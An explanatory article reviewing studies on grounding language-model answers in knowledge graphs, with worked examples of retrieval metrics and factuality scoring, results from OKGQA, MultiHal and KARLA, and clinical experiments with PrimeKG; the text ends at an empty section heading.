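# Does grounding language model answers in a knowledge graph reduce factual errors?

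## Knowledge graphs, retrieval and how factual errors are counted

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network whose nodes are entities (people, places, drugs, films) and whose links are named relations between them. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer many factual questions from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training, but it also produces fluent statements that are untrue. One remedy is to search a knowledge graph first and put the facts found there into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Bonifati, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, survey more than two dozen such methods and note that mainstream databases such as PostgreSQL and Neo4j now support the technique. Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*,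 point out that the graph is useful on the assumption that its facts are correct with respect to the question.

Each fact in the graph is a triple, written as subject, relation, object. Six triples make a small graph:

- (France, president, Emmanuel Macron)
- (Emmanuel Macron, spouse, Brigitte Macron)
- (France, capital, Paris)
- (France, borders, Germany)
- (Germany, president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier)
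- (Frank-Walter Steinmeier, spouse, Elke Büdenbender)

*Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) uses the question "Who is the spouse of the president of France?" to illustrate a rule for choosing triples. France is the only entity the question names, so it is the seed entity, the node where the search starts. Each step along a link is a hop, and the answer is two hops away, through Emmanuel Macron. Neither of the two triples on that route is enough by itself. The rule is to keep a triple that connects with another kept triple to reach the answer, and not to keep one merely because it shares a word with the question.

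### From question to answer

The pipeline begins with entity linking, which matches a word such as "France" to a node in the graph. This is harder than it looks because a large graph also contains an ocean liner called France and the novelist Anatole France. Many experiments skip this step. For example, *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) gives every system it tests the correct seed entities, so its results don't reflect linking errors.

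Next, a retriever selects triples near the seed entity. In SubgraphRAG, the system that Li, Miao and Li (2024) present in *Simple Is Effective*, a small neural network scores the candidate triples, and the system keeps as many of the best as the language model can handle. Suppose that for the question about France, this retrieved subgraph consists of four triples: France's president, France's capital, France's border with Germany, and Germany's president. The question needs two triples, France's president and his spouse, and only the first was retrieved. Triple recall, the share of the needed triples that were retrieved, is therefore 1/2. Triple precision, the share of the retrieved triples that are needed, is 1/4. The question also fails on answer coverage, which measures only whether the correct answer occurs somewhere in the supplied facts, because Brigitte Macron's name is missing. Replacing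 the capital triple with the spouse triple would raise recall to 1 and precision to 1/2, and would supply the answer.

Answer coverage is the loosest of the three. The answer's name can appear in the subgraph through an unrelated fact even when the chain of triples needed to reach it is missing. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, examined 11 three-hop questions whose subgraph contained the answer and found three where the needed chain did not lead to it.

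The selected triples then have to be turned into text, most simply by joining their parts, as in "France president Emmanuel Macron." Canedo wrote the same subgraphs in seven formats. On a scale from 0 to 1, five scored between 0.58 and 0.59, and the other two scored about 0.50. Those two identified relations only by their Wikidata codes, such as P166 for "award received". The codes probably caused the lower scores, but this isn't proven because the two formats also differed from the rest in syntax.

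The text goes into a prompt with the question and an instruction, and the wording of the instruction matters a good deal. A strict prompt restricts the model to the supplied facts, while a permissive one also lets it use its parametric knowledge. If the spouse triple is absent, a model that follows the strict prompt should decline to answer, even though it may well have learned who Brigitte Macron is in training. Under the permissive prompt, it can use that knowledge to answer.

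Last, a script extracts the answers from the model's reply. SubgraphRAG's prompt instructs the model to give an explanation and then list each answer after the marker "ans:", which makes the reply easy to parse. The way the script handles replies can decide a result. When Canedo changed how it handled those without the marker, the difference between the two prompts changed sign in one comparison, even though the stored replies were the same.

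### The graphs in the experiments

Four graphs supply most of the facts. Wikidata is a volunteer-edited graph hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia. DBpedia, a community project coordinated by the DBpedia Association, automatically extracts triples from Wikipedia, largely from the fact boxes beside its articles. PrimeKG, a biomedical graph from Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard, merges twenty medical resources to connect diseases with drugs, genes and symptoms. Freebase belonged to Google and has not been maintained since it closed in 2016.

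Several popular sets of test questions still depend on Freebase, which is no longer updated. It lists François Hollande as president of France, so a model that gives today's correct answer can be marked wrong. The answer keys also have worse problems than age. Cattaneo and colleagues cite an audit which estimated that only 30 to 60% of the questions in widely used sets, including two based on Freebase, were factually correct. They checked every item in their own test set, GTSQA, against a Wikidata snapshot from July 2025.

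### Scoring a short answer

The simplest measure is Hits by exact match, which counts a question as a hit if at least one of the model's answers is identical to a correct one. Hits@1 uses only the first answer in the list. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) gives the example of a model that replies "pear, apple, banana" when the answer is "apple". Hits@1 is then 0, but a common miscalculation makes it 1. Even when calculated correctly, Hits doesn't penalize the two wrong answers, and it can count a correct answer as wrong because of a spelling difference.

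Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The usual method comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test, and ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision P is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no words overlap.

Suppose the reference answer is "Brigitte Macron" and the model replies "Emmanuel Macron". One of the two words in each matches, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. Now suppose the model replies correctly, "The spouse of the president of France is Brigitte Macron." Without its articles, this sentence has eight words, two of which match. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.4, which is lower than the false answer's score.

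| Reply | Exact match of the whole reply | Token F1 | Penalty scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigitte Macron | 1 | 1.0 | +1 |
| The spouse of the president of France is Brigitte Macron | 0 | 0.4 | +1 |
| Emmanuel Macron | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Careful experimenters extract the answer from the sentence before scoring it, which fixes the problem in the second row but not in the last two. Exact match gives both the refusal and the false statement a zero, and token F1 scores the false statement higher here. Because a refusal does not misinform anyone, this is the most serious defect of both measures for measuring factual errors.

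Two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One answered 22% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong. The other answered 24% correctly, almost never declined and got 75% wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer.

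The last column of the table follows *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval systems that gives 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. If each correct answer counts as perfect, the two OpenAI models would average −0.04 and −0.51. Some graph studies use a similar scale. *KERAG* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy minus the rate of false answers, and found that having the model reason step by step over the retrieved facts prevented false answers on 18% of questions, mostly because it said "I don't know" instead. Exact match would have shown almost none of that improvement. F1 can also make refusals look like errors. When Canedo gave models an unrelated subgraph under the strict prompt, F1 fell to 0.005, which Canedo interprets as models declining to answer.

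### Scoring a paragraph

Longer answers mix true and false statements, so a single right-or-wrong mark does not suit them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced *FActScore*, which splits an answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information, then reports the percentage supported by a chosen source, normally Wikipedia. If an answer about Brigitte Macron makes four claims and the source supports three, it scores 75%.

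FActScore leaves out refusals. In the original test, on biographies, ChatGPT scored 58.3% on the prompts it answered, and the 14.2% it declined did not affect the score. FActScore also measures precision but not recall, so cutting the four-claim answer down to its one safest sentence would raise its score to 100%. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong spouse lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name. An unsupported claim can also be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by hand and found that three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the fact was not on the page about the person. For instance, Wikipedia's page on the newspaper Românul lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but his own page does not.

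SAFE, a similar measure from 2024, replaces Wikipedia with the web. A language model sends repeated queries to Google Search and judges whether the results support each claim. Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, applied both measures to paragraph-length answers. Without a graph, GPT-4o scored 82.5% by SAFE and 55.3% by FActScore. The web covers more than Wikipedia does, which probably explains much of the gap, though the checking procedures differ too. This makes a SAFE score from one study hard to compare with a FActScore from another. Like FActScore, SAFE doesn't account for how brief an answer is, and errors in the search results can carry over into its scores.

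### Three conditions, and what an average gain conceals

To measure what a graph contributes, researchers put the same questions to the same model under three conditions. In the baseline, the model gets no triples. In the second condition, it gets the subgraph that the retriever returned, including any errors. In the third, it gets an oracle graph, which is built from the known correct reasoning and meant to contain the triples needed for the answer. Researchers can then express the retriever's improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the oracle's improvement.

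Experimenters build oracles in different ways, and oracles do not always contain the answer. Cattaneo and colleagues had a language model write each question from a sampled piece of Wikidata, checked it by running a formal query, and kept the supporting triples as the oracle. They then dropped the few test questions that GPT-4o-mini could not answer from those triples, which guaranteed that model a perfect oracle score. Canedo started from existing questions, extracted the triples from the formal query that came with each one, and added nearby facts to reach 50. For one of the two question sets, the resulting oracle contained the answer to only 16 of 43 questions.

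The average gain from adding a graph is the score with the graph minus the baseline score. This equals the number of wrong answers that are corrected minus the number of right answers that become wrong. For example, if a model alone answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and with the graph it corrects 30 of its 60 wrong answers but gets 8 of its 40 right ones wrong, its score rises by 22, to 62.

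| | Right with graph | Wrong with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong alone | 30 | 30 |

Suppose a language model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. Adding a knowledge graph corrects 30 of its wrong answers but spoils 8 of its right ones, so it now has 62 right, a gain of 22 points. A graph that corrected 22 answers and spoiled none would show the same gain and be much safer to install. The average doesn't show the 8 people who would have had a correct answer without the graph.

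The split also shows why a gain may not carry over to a stronger model. In the example, the graph corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils a fifth of the right ones. If those rates held for a model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right alone, the graph would correct 10 answers and spoil 16, leaving 74 right. The break-even point is about 71 right answers alone. The rates will vary between models, but a better model leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. On Mintaka, a set of human-written questions, Cattaneo and colleagues measured 79.1% Hits for GPT-5-mini alone and 79.7% with triples from a retriever called RoG. We can't tell from these averages whether the 0.6-point gain came from changing very few answers or from many corrections that were mostly cancelled out by spoiled answers.

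### Irrelevant, missing and false triples

Researchers often blame bad answers on "noise", a word that covers at least three faults. Sun and colleagues use it for surplus facts that may confuse the model, while Sui and colleagues use it for links they deliberately falsified or deleted. The small graph about France shows how these faults differ.

An irrelevant triple, such as (France, borders, Germany), is true but does not help answer the question. It takes up space and could lead a model to name Elke Büdenbender, the wife of Germany's president, but the prompt still contains the two triples that give the right answer.

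A missing triple is a true fact that the question requires but the graph does not contain. If the graph lacks (Emmanuel Macron, spouse, Brigitte Macron), no retriever can supply the second hop. The model gets the same prompt when the triple is in the graph but the retriever fails to return it, so an experimenter cannot distinguish the two failures from the answer alone. The first failure requires a more complete graph, and the second requires a better retriever.

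One of the methods that Sui and colleagues use to damage a graph creates false triples by pointing a link at the wrong entity. It could turn the first triple into (France, president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier), which adds a falsehood and removes the true fact that contradicted it. A model that follows the strict prompt would then go from France to Steinmeier to Elke Büdenbender, and give a wrong answer without making anything up. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a factual error as a conflict with the world and a hallucination as a conflict with the model's training data or its input. By their definitions, a model that disregards the false triple and answers "Brigitte Macron" has hallucinated, even though its answer is correct.

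## Paragraph-length answers with and without facts from DBpedia

Sui and colleagues used a benchmark called OKGQA to test answers that explain something rather than give a single name or date. They put open-ended questions to five language models, with and without facts from DBpedia, and measured the share of claims that a reference source supports. When GPT-4o answered alone, about 45% of its claims had no support in Wikipedia. With facts from DBpedia, that fell to about 25%. Retrieved Wikipedia text brought most of the same improvement, so much of the benefit does not depend on using a graph.

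### The questions and their neighbourhoods

A language model wrote the questions from templates, and scores from three human raters guided revisions of its instructions. The questions fall into five types.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 89 | What did Albert Einstein contribute to physics? |
| Explanatory | 251 | Why did Nixon resign in 1974? |
| Predictive | 165 | In which fields might Tesla innovate next? |
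| Comparative | 146 | How do the leadership styles of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates differ? |
| Critical | 199 | How do you judge Martin Luther King's impact on the civil rights movement? |

Every question started from entities in DBpedia. Sui and colleagues state that DBpedia can answer all of them, but their own check found a complete chain of relations between the relevant entities for 87% of the questions. Either way, the questions suit the graph better than an ordinary user's questions would.

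For each question, the researchers collected every triple within two hops of the entities mentioned, an average of 8,213 links between 7,171 nodes. Written as text, these came to about 349,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than GPT-4o can process at once, so the researchers reduced this text with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages.

The method imagines a walker who starts at a seed entity and follows links at random, but sometimes jumps back to a seed entity. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there, so nodes with many short routes to the seed entities score highly. The scores satisfy

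p = αAᵀp + (1 − α)s

Here p lists the scores of all the nodes, and A holds the probability of moving from each node to each of its neighbours. The list s has a 1 for each seed entity and a 0 for every other node, and α is the probability that the walker continues instead of jumping back. The researchers applied the formula repeatedly, at most 100 times, until the scores almost stopped changing, and then deleted every node with a score below 0.00001.

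The researchers' cutoff mostly removes neighbours of nodes that have very many links. Suppose the walker spends 1% of its time at the node for the United States, which has 5,000 neighbours. Each neighbour receives at most 0.01 / 5,000 = 0.000002 of the walker's time by that route, so the cutoff removes it unless other links also lead to it. On average, 48 nodes and 152 links remained, or about 2,450 tokens.

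The pruning doesn't depend on what the question asks about its entities, so questions about France's president and France's wine would start from the same 48 or so nodes. The next step is to choose the facts that fit the question.

### Single triples, paths and connected subgraphs

A small language model converts the question, and the text of each node and link, into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The k nodes most similar to the question receive prizes, from k for the best match down to 1, and all other nodes receive 0. Links receive prizes in the same way. Sui and colleagues then compared three ways of turning prizes into a selection:

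- Triple retrieval takes a fixed number of single triples with the highest total prizes.
- Path retrieval starts at several high-prize nodes and extends chains from them link by link. It returns the chains with the highest prizes after subtracting a cost for each link.
- Subgraph retrieval returns one connected piece of the graph, which may branch.

The subgraph method comes from He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, who treated the selection of facts as a Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree problem. Among all connected subgraphs S, the aim is to find the one with the highest value of

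score(S) = prizes of the nodes in S + prizes of the links in S − C × number of links in S

where C is a fixed cost per link. A higher C gives a smaller subgraph.

Suppose the question is "Who is the spouse of the president of France?" and the graph has five nodes: France, Emmanuel Macron, Brigitte Macron, Paris and Germany. The value of k is 3. The node prizes are 3 for France, 2 for Brigitte Macron, 1 for Paris and 0 for the others. The link prizes are 3 for "president", 2 for "spouse", 1 for "capital" and 0 for "borders". Each link has a penalty of 3.

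| Connected subgraph | Node prizes | Link prizes | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| France, Emmanuel Macron | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| France, Emmanuel Macron, Brigitte Macron | 5 | 5 | 6 | **4** |
| France, Emmanuel Macron, Brigitte Macron, Paris | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| All five nodes | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

No other connected subgraph scores above 3, so the method returns exactly the two triples that the question needs. Emmanuel Macron has no prize of his own but is included because he connects France to his wife. Triple retrieval limited to two triples would return the president and capital triples and miss the spouse triple, which contains the answer. France's prize counts towards each triple that mentions France, so the president triple totals 6, the capital triple 5 and the spouse triple only 4.

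The best subgraph also depends on the penalty for each link. With a penalty of 1 it includes Paris as well, but with a penalty of 4 it contains only France and supplies no triples. Requiring the subgraph to be connected can also do harm when a question is about two people, such as Jobs and Gates. The method leaves one of them out if the penalty for the links between them exceeds the value of the facts about that person.

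Standard algorithms for this problem accept prizes only on nodes, so He and colleagues adapted the graph. If a link's cost is higher than its prize, they subtract the prize from the cost. If the prize is higher, they replace the link with a node whose prize is the difference. At a cost of 1, the "president" link would become a node with a prize of 2, joined to France and Emmanuel Macron by zero-cost links.

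On WebQSP, a set of questions about Freebase, this retrieval cut the average graph from 1,371 nodes to 18. Removing the retrieval step from G-Retriever lowered Hits@1 from 70.5% to 63.8%. He and colleagues also checked by hand whether the nodes and links that models cited as evidence existed. On graphs that describe pictures, 77% of the nodes G-Retriever cited existed, against 31% for a model that received the graph only as a learned embedding, not as text. This is evidence that G-Retriever invents fewer citations, but it doesn't show whether answers about the world become more accurate, which OKGQA measures.

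### The results for five models

The table gives FActScores, the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. Sui and colleagues ran the Wikipedia text condition only on the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Alone | Wikipedia text | Triples | Paths | Connected subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | – | 62.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
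| Mistral 7B | 44.4 | – | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.9 | – | 58.1 | 61.2 | 63.7 |

Graph facts improved every model's score, with connected subgraphs adding 19 to 23 points. Gemma 2, the weakest model without the graph, scored higher with it than GPT-4o did without it. Paths and subgraphs beat single triples by about three points or more, which fits the example above, where separate triples lost the relevant link. Paths and subgraphs scored about the same except with Gemma 2. For GPT-4o, they differed by 0.3 points, less than the reported margin of error for the path score alone.

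Prompting GPT-4o to reason more, without giving it outside information, did not make its answers more factual. Its factuality score fell from 55.3% to 54.3% when the researchers told it to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The score fell to 53.2% when they sampled several lines of reasoning and took the most consistent result. Both techniques did improve the ratings that an AI judge gave the answers for relevance and comprehensiveness.

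The gain in percentage points was smaller on SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search, than on FActScore. GPT-4o's SAFE score rose from 82.5% without added facts to 90.8% with a connected subgraph. But unsupported claims fell by similar proportions on the two measures, 45% on FActScore and 48% on SAFE.

An unsupported claim can still be true, as the wide gap between GPT-4o's two starting scores suggests. *Beyond Precision* (2026) accounts for this by having the judge sort claims into supported, contradicted and not supported. OKGQA's scores do not separate contradicted claims from those that merely lack evidence, so the fall from 45% to 25% does not measure a change in the share of false statements.

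### Graph facts against Wikipedia text

GPT-4o gained 14 points over answering alone when given retrieved Wikipedia text, and 20 when given paths from the graph. GPT-4o-mini gained 15 and 20. On these figures, someone who already has a good text search would get 70 to 75% of the improvement without a knowledge graph.

The baseline probably makes both gains look a little too large, because the prompt for the graph conditions includes a few worked examples of questions and answers, while the 55.3% comes from a prompt with none. Four worked examples alone raised GPT-4o to 57.5%. Compared with that score, the graph adds 18 points and Wikipedia text adds 12, so text still accounts for two thirds of the gain.

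The cause of the remaining six points is less clear. The Wikipedia condition used IRCoT, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching for paragraphs. The graph conditions in the table did not use step-by-step reasoning, so the two arms differ in more than their source of facts. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by one point when it had no outside facts, and by about one point in each of the triple and path conditions. If it had a similar effect in the Wikipedia condition, it would explain roughly one of the six points. But IRCoT also uses the reasoning to decide what to search for, which could raise or lower the score by much more.

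The graph search also had an advantage because the questions came with links to their DBpedia entities. It could start at the right node, while the text search had to find the right pages. Sui and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia paragraphs introduced irrelevant or conflicting information, but they did not test this explanation. A cleaner experiment would give the model Wikipedia paragraphs about the same entities, at the same length and with the same instructions as the triples.

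Text may also retain information that a graph loses. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compared plain text retrieval with methods that first organise a text into a graph or similar structure. On creative writing tasks based on novels, one of the structured methods was the most faithful to its sources, at 70.9%, but plain retrieval covered more of the relevant evidence. These results are only loosely comparable to OKGQA's, because the structures were built from the texts and not taken from a curated graph like DBpedia.

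### Does the scoring favour the graph?

DBpedia's triples come from Wikipedia, which is also FActScore's reference source, so a model that repeats them will tend to score well even where Wikipedia is wrong. It will also avoid true claims that Wikipedia omits, which FActScore would have marked as unsupported. This could inflate the gain over the model answering alone. It is less likely to inflate the difference between supplying graph facts and supplying Wikipedia text, since both come from Wikipedia. The improvement on SAFE is some reassurance because SAFE uses Google, which searches a much wider range of pages, but this check isn't fully independent because Wikipedia often appears among the results.

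The kind of question may be a bigger problem. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that FActScore assumes nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. That assumption works for a date of birth but works badly for an opinion about Martin Luther King's legacy or a guess about Tesla's next product. In OKGQA, 43% of the questions are predictive or critical. If a model given triples replaces a speculation about solar power with "Tesla acquired SolarCity in 2016", its score rises even though it has not corrected any error.

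Sui and colleagues report that graph facts helped particularly on questions that ask for evaluations, predicted outcomes or explanations of causes, which they attribute to the reasoning such questions need. The same pattern would appear if models were just replacing opinions with checkable facts, and the published scores can't separate the two explanations. VeriScore would help because it extracts only verifiable claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes it as a response to earlier measures that don't do this, and also criticizes SAFE because its relevance check discards many verifiable claims.

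GPT-4o-mini judged which claims had support, and it was also one of the models under test. A preference for its own style is unlikely to explain the gains, because each model's answers with the graph were compared with its own answers without it, and models from other companies improved just as much. Mistakes in its judgments are a more serious concern. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

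To address doubts about the judge, Sui and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also score the answers to 100 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between pairs of judges, it was 0.74 to 0.78 for FActScore and 0.70 to 0.74 for SAFE. The choice of judge therefore matters little, although three small models could make the same mistakes. Three human experts also rated the answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the automatic ones. But the experts rated relevance, comprehensiveness, "correctness" and usefulness, and the study defines correctness as how clearly and specifically the answer responds to the question. This check did not compare the judge's verdicts on individual facts with human verdicts.

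Shorter answers could also explain part of the gain, because neither measure counts omissions, and OKGQA does not report the number of claims per answer. GPT-4o's comprehensiveness rating rose from 65.4% to 76.6% with a connected subgraph, which is indirect evidence against this explanation. However, comprehensiveness ratings also rose with chain-of-thought prompting, which made the answers slightly less factual. A count of the claims in each answer would be much more convincing evidence.

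### Newer tests

All five models in OKGQA date from 2024. In *MultiHal*, Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with Wikidata, using 7,095 questions in six languages from seven existing benchmarks. They compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B with and without paths from the graph. They scored each answer by semantic similarity, comparing its embedding with that of the correct answer. Adding paths raised similarity by 0.12 to 0.36 for every model and language.

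This evidence mostly concerns a different situation, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. About 95% of the material comes from four benchmarks with mainly short answers, such as SimpleQA, where the average answer is 11 characters long. The paths also came from searching Wikidata for routes between the entities in the question and those in the correct answer. GPT-4o mini then rated the paths with access to the correct answer, and only the best-rated ones were kept. A real retriever doesn't have the answer in advance, so these paths are close to an oracle graph.

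Results were worse where the reference answers were longer. Reference answers in the HaluBench benchmark average 273 characters, or about two or three sentences. On its 182 medical research questions, Gemini's similarity score fell from 0.65 without knowledge-graph paths to 0.17 with them, and the other two models' scores fell slightly. Lavrinovics and colleagues suggest that a medical graph would work better than Wikidata for such questions. They also note that their prompts asked for concise answers while many reference answers repeat the question, which can give a correct reply a low similarity score. MultiHal's results therefore neither confirm nor contradict OKGQA's for paragraph-length answers.

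A closer match is *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026), which asked four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from 2025, to write biographies of 100 people. In one condition, the prompt contained every one-hop fact about the person from YAGO, a general knowledge graph built mainly from Wikidata. The paper reports both the FActScore and the average number of claims, which together give a rough count of supported and unsupported claims per biography.

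| Qwen3 size (parameters) | FActScore, alone → with graph | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.8 → 53.1 | 9 → 17 | 31 → 15 |
| 1.7 billion | 23.7 → 55.5 | 9 → 17 | 30 → 13 |
| 4 billion | 24.2 → 56.8 | 9 → 19 | 30 → 14 |
| 8 billion | 26.4 → 58.2 | 10 → 18 | 29 → 13 |

The models wrote 30 to 33 claims per biography, down from about 40, but the number of supported claims nearly doubled, so writing less does not explain the higher percentage. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) recommends reporting the number of supported claims alongside precision for this reason, as a measure of detail. The result is the best available answer to the concern about omissions in OKGQA, though it applies to a simpler task, because each biography has one seed entity and does not require finding a path between facts.

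For KARLA, Crespin and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models to look up a fact in YAGO each time they are about to state one. The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.9% and wrote 41 claims per biography, about 24 of them supported. It gave more correct detail than the version with all the facts in its prompt, but also made about three more unsupported claims per biography.

Much of KARLA's success depended on a short description of the person from YAGO, which the system adds to the prompt before the model starts to write. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 58.9% to 39.1%, even though the model could still look up individual facts. A sentence of ordinary text identifying the right person apparently helped about as much as all the other lookups combined. The experiment didn't test retrieved Wikipedia text, so it can't show whether a graph works better than text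 for biographies.

Neither MultiHal nor KARLA tests a frontier model from 2026. In OKGQA, the gain from adding DBpedia facts did not shrink as the models got better. But without those facts the models scored only 41% to 55%, so the results don't show whether the gain would shrink for a model that already gets most of its claims right.

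## Clinical questions: facts the model knows and facts it cannot know

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested four OpenAI models on medical exam questions, most of which the models already answered correctly without a graph. Adding facts from PrimeKG did not clearly change their scores. On questions about invented medical facts, the same system raised accuracy from about 22% to nearly 100%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when it supplies something the model did not learn in training and cannot work out. This conclusion is too strong, because models often fail to recall facts they were trained on.

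### PrimeKG and medical exam questions

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Vishwanath and colleagues found that three general-purpose models beat two clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru followed up with an experiment to test whether a graph would do better than documents. The knowledge graph PrimeKG is a natural choice because it describes 17,080 diseases with about four million relationships (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023, *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*). The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

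The simpler of the two retrieval methods finds nodes whose names are close in meaning to the question and puts the triples around them into the prompt. The other method uses an agent, in this case GPT-4.1 with access to the database, which works in four steps:

1. It matches medical terms in the question to nodes in PrimeKG.
2. It writes a query in Cypher, a language for searching graph databases. A query might ask for every drug that treats diphtheria.
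3. It runs the query, and rewrites it up to twice if the query fails or returns nothing.
4. It passes the results to the model under test.

GPT-4.1 wrote the queries for all four models, so bad Cypher from a weak model didn't lower that model's score. In early trials, none of the queries returned anything because GPT-4.1 made up node names. Adding the matching step and a few worked examples raised the share of queries that returned something to 82%.

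| Model | Alone | Simple retrieval | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

The largest change, GPT-4o-mini's fall of 3.4 points with simple retrieval, amounts to five questions out of 150. The margin of error is 4 to 7 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of three points, though not one of 20 points like those in OKGQA. In an earlier pilot with eight questions, the graph seemed to help weak models by 25 points (two questions) and hurt strong ones by 12.5 points (one question), but this pattern did not appear in the larger test.

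Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's explanation is that the models had already learned the facts PrimeKG could supply. This is plausible for GPT-5.2, which had only 7% of its answers left to correct. It is less convincing for GPT-4.1-nano, which got 29% wrong. The graph may not have supplied the facts those questions needed. For example, an exam question can depend on which test a doctor should order first, which PrimeKG may not cover. The 82% figure doesn't show whether the graph supplied the needed facts, because it counts every query that returned anything. The study reports no triple recall for MedQA and has no oracle graph.

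A different public graph did raise MedQA scores. *MedKGent* (2025) describes a graph that a language model extracted from about 10 million abstracts in PubMed, the public index of medical research. Adding facts from the graph improved the accuracy of all five models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo gained the most, rising from 59.9% to 68.3%. These models are older than those in the PrimeKG test, and GPT-3.5-turbo had more wrong answers to correct than any model in that test. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that public medical facts are redundant.

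Evidence from Japanese medical questions is mixed. In *Exploring the Role of Knowledge Graph-Based RAG in Japanese Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) added facts from a public medical database and measured how closely the answers resembled reference answers, which isn't the same as accuracy. Scores moved by less than one point for five of nine models. Chen and colleagues suggest that models often already had the knowledge. In their example, a model asked which vegetables people on warfarin should avoid correctly named those rich in vitamin K. But the retrieved fact they single out as helpful, that warfarin lowers the concentration of clotting factors, doesn't mention vitamin K or vegetables, so it may have made no difference because it didn't contain the answer.

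### Invented drugs and diseases

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on facts they could not have seen by generating a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms and writing 150 four-option questions about it. The models scored between 21.3% and 23.3% without the graph, about what guessing would give, and between 98.7% and 100% with the agent. GPT-5.2 did no better alone than GPT-4.1-nano, because general ability doesn't help a model guess what a made-up drug treats. The result held on newly generated versions of the graph, with gains of 72 to 82 points.

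A mixed test then used one graph containing 24 real textbook pairings of a disease with a drug and 80 invented ones.

All four models answered every question about the real facts correctly, with or without the agent. On the invented facts, their unaided scores ranged from 22.5% for GPT-4.1-nano to 32.5% for GPT-4.1, and the agent raised all of them to 100%.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru chose known facts that the models reliably get right, so the graph could not improve those answers. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that a graph adds nothing to what a model has learned. This half of the test could reveal only harm, and there was none. That is mildly reassuring about the risk of a graph making correct answers wrong, although the graph agreed with the models on all 24 facts.

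The invented facts have the opposite problem, because their answers were very easy to find. A short program that looked up the disease and picked the matching option, without a language model, also scored 100% on both groups. Gains of 68 to 78 points are therefore close to the most a graph could add in a four-option test when the model doesn't know the fact, the graph contains it and one lookup finds it. Hospital records would be much harder to search. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave a test on a real private clinical graph to future work.

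The gain also did not depend on using a graph. In a further test, the researchers wrote 40 invented facts into ordinary text and asked 80 questions about them. The model scored 20% unaided and 100% with the relevant passage in the prompt. Extracting the facts into a graph first also gave 100%, but needed only 40 calls to a language model instead of 80, because each extracted fact could be reused to answer a second question without another call.

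### Real drugs approved in 2026

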